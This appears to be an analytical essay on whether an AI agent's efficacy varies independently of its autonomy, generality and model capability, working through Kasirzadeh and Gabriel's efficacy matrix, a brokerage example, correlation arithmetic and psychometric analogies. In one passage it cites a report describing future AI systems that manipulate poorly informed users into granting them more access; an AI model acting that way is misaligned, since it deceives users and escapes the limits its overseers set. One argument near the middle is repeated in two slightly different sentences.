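# Does an AI agent's efficacy vary independently of its autonomy, generality and model capability?

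## What efficacy means and why its independence is disputed

An AI agent is a system, today usually a language model with tools, that pursues goals by acting in an environment such as a code repository, a web browser, a company's customer records or a public road. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces conflicting uses of the word "agent" in computer science back to the 1970s, and its meaning is still disputed. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes the statement in Singapore's governance framework of January 2026 that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent".

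Researchers have found it hard to agree on a yes-or-no definition of an AI agent, so many now grade systems on several properties. One of these is efficacy, an agent's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters to people. Researchers disagree about whether efficacy deserves its own scale, because an agent's impact may reflect little more than how good its model is.

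### Model, scaffold and access

A modern agent has three parts. The model is the trained network that reads text or images and writes a response. The scaffold is the software around the model that runs its tools, memory and loops. It passes the model's requests to tools, returns the results, and calls the model again until the task ends. Access consists of the tools, permissions and connections that a deployment gives the model, which determine the agent's action space, the set of actions it can take. Many papers call access "affordances", which Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* defines as the "resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has available. Security researchers divide agents in a similar way. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a tuple (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T the set of tools,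 E the environment in which the agent runs, and P the agent's authority and privileges.

Suppose a brokerage builds a trading assistant with a price feed, a library of research reports and a chat window. The model studies the market and recommends trades, and a client decides whether to place them. Later the firm adds an order-entry tool and credentials for the client's account, and the same model, without retraining, places the trades itself. It would score the same as before on a written test of trading judgment, but its mistaken forecasts now lead directly to trades with the client's money, whereas before the client could ignore them.

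Three other properties of this assistant could also change. *Autonomy* is how far an agent acts without human direction, approval or intervention. The firm could make the client approve every order, or let the assistant trade all month and then send a statement. *Generality* is the breadth of tasks and domains in which an agent works effectively. The assistant would be more general if it also handled tax returns and mortgage applications well. *Goal complexity* is how intricate a goal the agent can break down and pursue. Buying a hundred shares when the market opens is a simple goal, while halving a portfolio's risk by June without a large tax bill is more complex because its subgoals conflict.

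*Model capability* is harder to pin down because papers define "capability" differently. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical account in which a system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it tried. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) defines capabilities as the actions a system can execute autonomously over the tools and resources it has access to. If capabilities include tool access, the brokerage added a capability when it switched on order entry, and nobody could raise an agent's impact through access while its capability stayed the same. The dispute would then be settled by definition. The question is substantive only if model capability means how well the underlying model performs tasks when given suitable tools, regardless of which tools a particular deployment gives it.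 In that sense, the assistant's capability did not change.

### The four-axis framework

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, preprint April 2025) treats efficacy as a separate dimension of AI agents. *Nature* published a version of the framework in August 2026. The paper starts from seven definitions of an agent. The oldest is from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which defines an agent as something that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find that all seven definitions involve some effect on an environment, and conclude that a system unable to influence any environment is not an agent.

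They go beyond the older definitions by grading that effect. They also grade autonomy, goal complexity and generality, though they concede that not all seven definitions mention generality. Each axis has six levels, from 0 to 5, and an agent's levels on all four make up its *agentic profile*.

| Axis | Level 0 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts only as its principal (the person or system it acts for) dictates | Does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Does all tasks without oversight or control |
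| Efficacy | Observes but changes nothing | For example, has a few constrained actions in the physical world | Has comprehensive control over a physical environment |
| Goal complexity | Pursues no goal | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Generates its own goals without bound and interprets vague objectives |
| Generality | Performs no task in any domain | Works across domains that call on different cognitive abilities | Performs the full range of human cognitive tasks |

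An efficacy level combines how much an agent can change within its environment with the kind of environment it acts in. The agent's impact ranges from none, when it only observes, through minor (local and temporary) and intermediate (substantial and lasting), to comprehensive, which approaches full control. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its outputs and act on them. In a physical environment, the agent acts on tangible objects itself, and some of the changes may be irreversible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a matrix to assign a level to each combination of impact and environment, and they score four existing systems with it.

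In an example close to the brokerage, they contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars. The three environment types don't fit this example well. Recommending trades is clearly mediated, but an order sent straight to an exchange gets there without a person handling it and doesn't act on a physical object.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place four properties of agents on separate axes. They argue that efficacy depends in large part on the environment and on the agent's tools, so the profile of the same underlying model "may vary hugely" from one deployment to another. This claim concerns what happens when a deployer changes the surroundings and leaves the model alone. They do not claim that the four properties vary freely of one another, and they offer no data on whether high scores tend to go together across the agents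 now in use. They call their efficacy levels heuristics for use before deployment. They suggest empowerment, a quantity from information theory for how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses, as a possible measure, but they do not calculate it for any real system.

They also expect single changes to move several axes. They write that better reasoning may raise both autonomy and goal complexity, and that building an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users sharply increases its efficacy. Yet they also argue that full autonomy is undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are limited and robustly aligned. That advice is useful only if someone can keep efficacy low while autonomy is high.

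The *Nature* version apparently contains a more explicit statement of independence, but for a different pair of axes, goal complexity and generality. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), the two often appear together but are analytically independent. For example, a system that manages global air traffic has very intricate goals in one domain, while a simple household assistant does easy tasks in many.

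### Other ways of dividing agency

Researchers disagree about which axes to use, and several well-known lists omit efficacy. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency: underspecification (the system can reach a goal without instructions on how), directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Chan and colleagues define directness of impact as the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human in between, and they say that autonomy corresponds to it most closely. It differs from efficacy because it does not depend on the size of the effect, so a trading assistant that places one-dollar orders unaided is as direct as one that places million-dollar orders.

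*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), lists four components of agenticness: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Environmental complexity depends on how hard it is to succeed in the environment, so a system that plays any board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess, regardless of the stakes. According to the paper, agenticness is not tied to physical embodiment, although physical consequences can raise the risks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by contrast, rate control over a physical environment above the same degree of control over a simulated one.

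Later lists of agent properties still differ. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, requires an agent to have measurable impact on an environment, but grades environmental interaction largely by how flexibly a system selects and combines actions, which is closer to skill than to consequence. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) lists preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, but not impact. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents on a single scale of autonomy. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public survey of deployed agents, followed Chan and colleagues' list in its first edition. Its next edition used autonomy, goal complexity, generality and "environmental interaction". It tested environmental interaction by asking whether a system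 has write access and can choose its tools.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the closest parallel claim, but about autonomy. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can change without changing the model's capability or its environment. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day in the background without supervision, and an agent with many tools can stop for the user's feedback. What they call agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, grows in this example with the number of tools. The example therefore separates autonomy from access to tools, but it doesn't address whether an agent's consequences depend on the model.

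### The objection from capability

The more serious objection to an efficacy axis applies whichever list is chosen: access has no effect unless the model can use it. A model that cannot follow a price feed, or that forgets its positions after a few steps, will leave an order-entry tool idle or send orders that the exchange rejects, while a model that can follow a market for a month can move millions with the same tool. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) presents a version of this view, in which a system's capabilities have some absolute limit and its affordances partly determine how close it gets to that limit in a given setting. On this view, access can only let a model use capabilities it already has.

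A bad model can also quickly lose a client's money. One could object that efficacy isn't supposed to measure accidents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the part of efficacy that depends on the agent as "the level of control it can exercise over outcomes", and a model that trades at random controls very little. I think this objection is only partly satisfying, because a regulator also cares about the lost money.

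The answer is only half satisfying, since the client's money is gone either way.

Impact also depends on access, though. A highly capable model with only a chat window cannot place trades. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) emphasizes access where the objector emphasizes capability, describing permission scope as the point at which abstract capability "turns into blast radius", the extent of the damage an agent could do. If impact requires both capability and access, the need for capability does not prove that more capable agents have more impact. The objector also needs the premise that access rises with capability.

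The premise has decent support, because deployers grant authority partly according to competence. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme at the oil company ExxonMobil that has five levels of capability, each with a ceiling on the autonomy the company may allow. An agent in the lowest class may run only when a person calls it, and only an agent in the highest class may qualify for delegated authority without step-by-step supervision. Shavit and colleagues similarly write that gains in performance and generality may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent in certain contexts. Capable systems might even enlarge their own access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes the possibility that advanced future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances.

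The way agents are rated can also make the axes correlate. Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and that the autonomy levels correlate with the generality levels in the levels of artificial general intelligence that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. The strongest form of the objection is that capability lets a model use its access, leads deployers to grant it more, and may one day let it obtain more by itself. Among the agents that people actually deploy, the axes would then rise together, and a separate efficacy score would add little to what a regulator could learn from a good test of the model.

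### What depends on the answer

The practical question is whether a regulator or deployer can rate an agent's impact separately from testing its model. The knowledge this requires is split among different parties. Shavit and colleagues distinguish three roles: the model developer, who broadly sets the system's capabilities; the system deployer, who connects the model to tools; and the user, who gives it a goal. A developer can test the model but will not see everywhere customers install it. The brokerage knows exactly what its order-entry tool can reach but may know little about where the model fails.

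If efficacy varies separately from capability, the brokerage or its supervisor can rate an agent's impact from its tools, account limits and market, and leave testing the model to the developer. But if impact closely follows capability, any rating based only on access goes out of date whenever the developer puts a stronger model behind the same tool.

ExxonMobil's procedure is a compromise between these positions. Reviewers first assess what the agent can do, which sets the upper limit on its autonomy. They then decide how much autonomy to permit within that limit by weighing the potential impact of its actions, how reversible they are and who is accountable for them. Zheng and colleagues apply this procedure to a data engineering agent that the company has deployed. They rate its capability as high but deliberately hold it to a lower level of autonomy. Because capability limits permitted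 autonomy without fixing it, the two are only partly separable.

Regulators face the same choice of target. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls the model a "decidedly suboptimal" target for regulation, since powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which covers thirty agents, similarly concludes that evaluating the model alone is insufficient, because an agent's results depend on its tools and autonomy level in each deployment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn of both needless burdens on low-impact systems and inadequate safeguards on high-impact ones.

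Apollo Research recommends auditing proposals to change an AI system's affordances. Under that policy, the brokerage would have needed an audit before it switched on order entry, which a policy covering only models would not have required because the model was the same.

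## Five things independence could mean, and what each requires

"Independent" has at least five meanings here, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. When the brokerage switched on order entry, its assistant gained efficacy while its model stayed the same. A defender of the efficacy axis could cite this as proof that efficacy is independent of capability. A critic could accept the example and still object that, among the agents firms run, those with order entry nearly always have better models. Both can be right, because they mean different things by "independent".

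| Sense | Definition | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional independence | Neither property is part of the definition of the other | A reading of both definitions that finds no overlap | One property appearing inside the other's definition |
| Free combination | High and low levels of the two properties can occur in any pairing | One real case of each pairing | A proof or a binding rule that excludes some pairing |
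| Separate adjustability | Someone can change one property while the other stays fixed | An intervention on one property, with the other measured before and after and found unchanged | Every available way of changing one property also moves the other |
| Statistical independence | Across a stated population, knowing one property tells you nothing about the other | A representative sample with no association between the two | A reliable association in that population |
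| No interaction | The effect of changing one property is the same at every level of the other | The same change, made at several levels, with equal effects | Unequal effects |

### Height, weight and body mass index

Definitional independence requires that neither definition mention the other, which we can check without data. Height and weight meet this requirement. Body mass index (BMI) and height do not, because BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Yet BMI correlates more weakly with height than weight does. *Use of Sex-Specific Body Mass Index to Optimize Low Correlation With Height* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed measurements of nearly half a million British adults. After adjustment for age, weight correlated with height at 0.27 among women and 0.41 among men, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. BMI correlated with height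 at only −0.12 and −0.06, because dividing by height squared cancels most of height's influence.

Correlation alone is no reason to drop an axis. Doctors record height and weight separately because tall thin people and short heavy people both exist and need different advice. Two measures can also be almost uncorrelated even when one is defined using the other, as BMI is with height. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention an agent's capabilities in their account of efficacy. If they mean model capability, the two are not definitionally independent, but efficacy scores could still turn out to be almost uncorrelated with capability scores.

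### Pairings that occur and pairings that cannot

Free combination can fail because a single pairing is impossible. A 100-metre fence can enclose a rectangle with almost no area, but never one larger than 625 square metres, so a short fence cannot enclose a large rectangular field. Someone who doubts that efficacy is a separate axis may think capability limits efficacy in the same way. On this view, a strong model may have little effect because it has no tools, but a weak model can never have much.

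One real agent is enough to show that a supposedly impossible combination is possible, however rare such agents are. Because this test ignores how common each combination is, it can't show whether the properties are statistically independent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems, and they give autonomy level 3 both to AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. AlphaGo gets efficacy level 1, because its moves change nothing outside the game, and Claude gets 3. Waymo's self-driving car has efficacy 4 and generality 2, while ChatGPT-3.5 has efficacy 2 and generality 3. On these ratings, efficacy can differ between systems with the same autonomy, and a less general system can have higher efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not rate model capability, so their ratings don't help settle the main dispute, which is whether efficacy can vary independently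 of capability.

### A hundred agents

Suppose a regulator surveys 100 agents, 50 with strong models and 50 with weak ones. Deployers have given write access (permission to change records) to 40 of the agents with strong models and 10 of those with weak models.

| | Write access | No write access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Weak model | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

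The usual correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no properties is phi. To calculate it, multiply the two cells where the properties agree, subtract the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

φ = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6

Statistical independence fails. The regulator should put the chance that an agent has write access at 50% before learning anything about it, and at 80% after learning that its model is strong. But free combination of capability and access holds, because every cell contains at least ten agents. Separate adjustability also holds, because any deployer can switch access on or off without changing the model. If deployers withdrew access from fifteen strong agents and gave it to fifteen weak ones, every cell would contain 25 agents and phi would fall to zero without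 anyone retraining a model. The phi of 0.6 reflects what deployers had decided when the regulator counted, and a survey that covered only famous products could distort it.

Rules can produce the same sort of correlation. Zheng and colleagues cap the autonomy level of an ExxonMobil agent at the number of its capability level, which permits fifteen of the twenty-five possible pairings. If the company spread its agents evenly over those fifteen, capability and permitted autonomy would correlate at exactly 0.5. A correlation in the company's records would therefore partly reflect its own policy. Zheng and colleagues aptly compare the arrangement to a human organisation, where a person who is fully able to do a job alone may still need approval.

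But efficacy also depends on how well an agent uses its access. Suppose that, with write access, a strong agent makes 90 lasting changes a day to its firm's records and a weak agent makes 30, while agents without access make none. In the original population, strong agents average 72 changes and weak ones 6. After the reallocation that brings phi to zero, strong agents still average 45 and weak ones 15. Deployers' choices account for part of the original gap, and strong models' better use of their access accounts for the rest. I think the critic's best reply to the example is that capability would still predict efficacy if deployers handed out access by lottery. The actual difference between strong and weak agents with access is an empirical matter, and depends partly on how errors accumulate over long tasks.

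### Interaction depends on the scale

In that example, write access adds 90 changes for a strong agent and 30 for a weak one, so capability and access interact. Whether two things interact often depends on how their effects are measured. A £2 luggage charge adds the same amount to a £10 taxi fare as to a £50 one, while a 20% night surcharge adds £2 to the first and £10 to the second. Only the surcharge interacts with the length of the trip when the increase is measured in pounds, and only the luggage charge does when it is measured as a percentage of the fare.

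Epidemiologists have met this problem with asbestos and smoking. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a review of the evidence, describes a 1979 study of American insulation workers in which smoking raised the risk of lung cancer about tenfold, asbestos about fivefold, and the two together about fiftyfold. Multiplying the separate risks predicts a fiftyfold increase, so there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale. Adding them predicts only about a fifteenfold increase, so the interaction is very large on the additive scale. A later meta-analysis, *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, pooled case-control studies and obtained odds ratios (roughly, how many times higher the odds of cancer are) of 1.70 for asbestos, 5.65 for smoking and 8.70 for both. Adding the two effects predicts 6.35 and multiplying them predicts 9.6, so the joint effect was larger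 than additive and, if anything, slightly smaller than multiplicative.

The levels of the efficacy scale have no natural unit, which makes the problem worse. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, moving an agent from a simulated to a physical environment raises its efficacy by two levels whether its impact is constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. These steps are equal because of how they numbered the levels, and nobody has measured whether the real differences in efficacy are equal. To test for interaction, researchers have to pick a unit, such as records changed or dollars moved, and say whether effects should add or multiply.

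One interaction, between model capability and write access, remains however the efficacy scale is stretched or compressed. Both sides accept that agents without write access change no records, so better models make no difference among them. Both also accept that better models make some difference among agents with access. The effect of capability therefore depends on access, and a defender of the efficacy axis should not claim that the two don't interact.

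### Which senses imply which

Statistical independence implies free combination, provided that both properties vary. If half the agents are strong and half have write access, independence means that a quarter of them fall in each cell, so every combination occurs. The example of the hundred agents shows that free combination does not imply statistical independence. Separate adjustability also implies free combination, as long as one property can be adjusted over its full range at both ends of the other. A deployer who could switch on write access only for strong models could never produce a weak agent with write access.

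For other pairs of senses, either can hold without the other. A person's blood group and the weekday of their birth occur in every combination and are unrelated, but nobody can adjust either one. Capability and access in the hundred agents can be adjusted but are correlated. Definitional independence guarantees none of the other four senses. For example, physicists define the temperature and pressure of a gas separately, but heating a sealed tank raises both. Capability and access would be statistically independent with 25 agents in each cell, but they would still interact.

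These distinctions resolve an apparent contradiction in Safin and Balta's *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which calls autonomy and agency "orthogonal axes" but also says they are coupled. By agency, Safin and Balta mean what a system can perceive and affect, which is close to what access provides. The two axes can vary independently, and the paper describes a configuration for each of the four pairings of high and low. These include a powerful tool that acts only when a person triggers each step, and an unsupervised monitor that reads new legislation and posts briefings but cannot alter any official record. The coupling concerns which configurations a prudent deployer would choose. An agent working without supervision has fewer people to catch its errors, so Safin and Balta recommend limiting what it can access. If deployers in regulated sectors followed this advice, autonomy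 and access would be *negatively* correlated there, whereas the critic expects all the axes to rise together.

### When two measures deserve two names

Psychologists have had a similar problem telling apart the personality traits they name. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a test that researchers still use and that Marsh and colleagues have recently extended. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulates the correlations among all the measures. Measures of the same trait should agree, which is convergent validity. They should also agree with each other more than measures of different traits do, which is discriminant validity. A measure can therefore fail because it correlates too highly with a measure of something else.

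To apply this to agents, a researcher could have a panel of experts rate each agent's efficacy and autonomy, then measure both again from system logs. The logs would measure efficacy by the number of lasting changes the agent made, and autonomy by the share of its actions that nobody approved. The panel's efficacy ratings should agree more closely with the logged number of changes than with either the logged share of unapproved actions or the panel's own autonomy ratings.

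This last requirement is the hardest to meet, because ratings by the same people share those people's biases. In one early data set that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty. The two ratings correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children were probably reporting a general impression of each classmate. Social intelligence, which psychologists had proposed as distinct from ordinary mental ability, failed in another way, because three parts of a test of it correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31, no more strongly than with tests of mental alertness.

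Because the requirement is relative, the phi of 0.6 in the example of the hundred agents isn't enough to tell whether access should have its own score. If two auditors separately listed each agent's permissions and their lists agreed at 0.95, access would be plainly distinct from capability, but if the lists agreed at only 0.5, an access score would add little to a capability test.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a version of this test on 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did (coefficients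 of 0.275 and 0.138). The method can separate concepts that differ. It distinguished refusing harmful requests from wrongly refusing harmless ones, and models that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other.

If a model that is better at reasoning is nearly always better at knowledge too, a generality score that counts the domains a model has mastered will mostly repeat its capability score. Desai and colleagues caution that they did not separate out a general ability that may raise all the scores together, so removing it could reveal finer distinctions. Lassiter and Bent reported that autonomy ratings rely on capability benchmarks, which is a case of shared method in Campbell and Fiske's sense. Desai and colleagues did not test efficacy, because they used only single-turn tasks, in which a model answers once and changes nothing.

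### Why a deployer can change access and leave the model alone

The main reason to expect that an agent's properties can be adjusted separately is that engineers build most current agents from separable parts. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) names this design after Descartes' division between mind and body. The model produces only text, and the scaffold holds the list of tools, the permissions and the rules for stopping and retrying. A deployer who deletes a tool from the list changes the agent's access without changing the trained network.

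Deployers can change autonomy in much the same way. Feng and colleagues, in their essay on levels of autonomy, describe five versions of one research agent with the same model, tools, environment and user request. They range from one that helps only when the user calls on it to one that the user just watches. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) likewise vary an AI's autonomy across scenarios while efficacy, generality and goal complexity stay the same. But an engineer has to check that nothing else changes, whereas researchers writing a scenario can stipulate it.

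This can be difficult to check. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes how the same model may be reliable or unstable depending on the wording of its prompts, the format of its memory and how it learns which tools it has. A deployer who adds a tool usually changes some of these as well, so the agent's measured performance can shift without any change to the model. Defining model capability as performance with *suitable* tools avoids the problem in principle, but someone still has to find those tools. Until they do, a small repair to the scaffold may reveal abilities that earlier tests missed, and a change in access will look like a change in capability.

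The separation may also be eroding. Developers increasingly train models on long sequences of tool use, which teaches them when to call a tool, when to stop and how to recover from a mistake. The scaffold used to control all of this. The paper also predicts that leading developers will sell model and scaffold as a single product. The two would still be distinct inside the product, but a customer such as the brokerage might be unable to change one without the other. Cutting off a model's tools also doesn't reduce its efficacy to zero, because a model that can only give advice can still influence people who rely on it.

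The argument from modular design has a further limit, which matters more for the dispute about efficacy. Modularity lets a developer give the assistant a better model as easily as the brokerage can remove its order-entry tool. If the assistant moves more money with the better model, its efficacy has risen along with its capability, while its access has stayed the same. Modularity is good evidence that access and model capability can be adjusted separately, but finding out whether efficacy stays the same when only the model changes requires changing the model and measuring the result.

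## What the definitions settle

Efficacy has to be defined before anyone swaps the brokerage's model and measures the result. If the definition includes the model's skill, a better model raises efficacy by definition, so the experiment can't test whether the two are independent. Likewise, greater autonomy raises efficacy by definition if the definition includes the absence of a human. The published scales are specific enough to check for both problems.

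### The rule behind the efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign efficacy levels with this matrix:

| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

They give no formula, but a simple one reproduces every entry. Number the impact rows from 1 (constrained) to 3 (comprehensive) and the environment columns from 1 (simulated) to 3 (physical). Then:

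efficacy level = impact row + environment column − 1

An agent that only observes gets 0 in any environment.

Because the rule only adds, very different agents can have the same efficacy level. Level 3 covers a program with complete control of a simulation, an assistant that substantially shapes what its users do, and a robot that can make a few small changes to real objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the assistant and the robot share a level, and they consider this reasonable because a consequential environment can amplify limited powers. The rule also has no level 1 or 2 for physical environments. A greenhouse camera that only watches the tomatoes has efficacy 0, but if the grower lets it open one vent, its efficacy jumps to 3.

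The columns only roughly reflect stakes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say an environment matters according to its consequences for human life and well-being, yet the greenhouse vent and a hospital ventilator share a column. They accept that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses and suggest speed, scale and reversibility as further dimensions.

Neither goal complexity nor generality is an input to the matrix, so efficacy is definitionally independent of both. Capability and autonomy are harder cases.

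### How far skill enters the score

On the wording alone, capability is one of the two components of efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base efficacy on the agent's "capabilities", meaning its control over outcomes, and on the kind of environment. A more skilful agent usually controls outcomes better, so a reader would expect skill to count towards efficacy.

However, their descriptions of the impact rows mostly concern actions. An agent belongs in the lowest active row if it has a limited set of actions or if its actions have limited effects. It moves up a row if the set is extensive or if the effects are larger and last longer. Someone could often judge this from a list of the agent's tools, without testing the model.

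Their score for AlphaGo shows which reading they follow in practice. They credit AlphaGo with complete mastery of its domain, so if control over outcomes meant skill, it would belong in the comprehensive row of the simulated column, which gives efficacy 3. They give it 1 because the game confines its effects. By the same reasoning, a program that picked legal moves at random would also get 1, despite being far less skilled.

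AlphaGo's efficacy score is low because none of its moves affects anything beyond the board. A shortage of possible moves doesn't explain the score, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention Go's vast action space as one of the main difficulties the program had to overcome.

Efficacy is harder to separate from skill at the top of the scale. The comprehensive row requires an agent to reshape its environment across several dimensions, "approaching full environmental control". An incompetent agent with every password to a power grid could black out a city, but that would not amount to controlling the grid. The agent would probably fall in the intermediate row, which requires only substantial and lasting change. A competent agent with the same passwords could reach the comprehensive row. The definitions therefore make efficacy partly dependent on capability, although this seems to matter mainly for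 agents with very wide access.

### Where efficacy overlaps with autonomy

A human can tell an agent what to do before it acts, or decide afterwards whether to carry out what it proposes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale concerns how much control the agent's principal has, and their mediated environment concerns whoever acts on the agent's output.

Efficacy and autonomy can vary independently, partly because the people who supervise a system may not be the people who act on its output. A website that generates legal advice for strangers all day, with no staff watching, is highly autonomous, but its environment is mediated because the strangers have to act on the advice. A crane that moves only while its operator holds a lever has no autonomy, but it moves physical loads directly.

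An approval step can lower an agent's autonomy and efficacy scores at the same time. Suppose an agent adjusts the dose on a hospital infusion pump, and the hospital starts requiring a nurse to confirm every change. The agent now relies on a human for its critical decisions, so its autonomy falls. The nurse's decision also stands between the agent's output and the patient, so the environment arguably changes from physical to mediated. By the matrix rule, that change lowers efficacy by one level in any active row. An auditor who found many such cases might conclude that autonomy and efficacy are correlated in hospitals, when the link comes from the wording of the two scales.

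Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't say whether human approval of an agent's actions counts as mediation. If it does, an agent that needs approval for every action can't reach efficacy 5, which requires comprehensive control of a physical environment, so the definitions rule out combining that level of efficacy with so little autonomy. If it doesn't, an agent that controlled a whole chemical plant while an engineer approved each step would score 5 with almost no autonomy.

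Their examples of efficacy change several things together. Unlike the financial adviser that only recommends trades, the one that executes them has a new tool, acts without a human in between, and controls a great deal of money. Similarly, in their medical example, one system suggests diagnoses for a physician to review, and the other administers treatment through connected devices.

Efficacy and autonomy are distinct properties that overlap only where a human stands between the agent's decision and its effect. Two unattended trading agents have the same autonomy but different efficacy if one is limited to $100 a day and the other to $1 million. Two advisers that can only recommend are both mediated, but they differ in autonomy if one answers when a client asks and the other watches the market and sends advice unprompted.

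How much such a human reduces an agent's impact is a separate question. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that can earn revenue alone and another that needs one simple approval to do so, and judge their risks to be similar. Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, needing that approval might lower the second agent's efficacy by a full level.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung resolves the overlap by treating human involvement entirely as part of efficacy. Efficacy is one of five dimensions of agency, and it depends on how far a human has to be in the control loop. A system has no efficacy if a human does all the acting on its information, low efficacy if it acts while a human supervises and corrects it, and high efficacy if it acts successfully on the physical world without assistance or monitoring. Dung's example of a being with high levels on every other dimension but no efficacy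 is a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes. The example clearly shows ability without impact, but the scale includes much of what others call autonomy.

The two efficacy scales rank language models and game-playing programs in opposite orders. Dung holds that a plain language model lacks even minimal efficacy because it only outputs text, while a game-playing program has a low level of efficacy because it acts on a virtual world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 at 2 and AlphaGo at 1.

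### Four profiles and their correlations

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply their framework to four systems. The last column below condenses the reasons they give for each efficacy level.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Basis of the efficacy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Affects only the outcomes of Go games |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Influences users' thinking but takes no action online |
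| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Works mainly through people but can also operate software |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Acts directly on roads and traffic, often irreversibly |

If the levels are treated as ordinary numbers, efficacy correlates with autonomy at 0.63, with goal complexity at 0.94 and with generality at 0.40.

A critic might cite the 0.94 correlation between goal complexity and efficacy as evidence that efficacy does not vary independently of model capability. Goal complexity is the axis closest to model capability, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that more capable agents can pursue more complex goals. One way they propose to measure it is to compare the length of the tasks an agent completes with the effort humans need for similar ones.

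The correlations across these four systems are not evidence for or against that claim. If two unrelated, normally distributed quantities are measured on four randomly chosen systems, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. Chance alone would therefore produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.40, in either direction, 60% of the time, one at least as strong as 0.63 about 37% of the time, and one at least as strong as 0.94 about 6% of the time. The last figure might be notable if the systems had been drawn at random, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel picked them to show how different agentic profiles can be.

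Small changes to the list overturn the results.

| Correlation of efficacy with | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four systems | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Without AlphaGo | 1.00 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Without Waymo | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| AlphaGo's efficacy raised from 1 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | −0.43 |

The last row shows how much the comparison depends on scoring AlphaGo by its reach. If Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had scored it by its mastery of Go, each of the four systems would have had matching levels of autonomy and efficacy, and a reader might well have concluded that the two axes measure the same thing.

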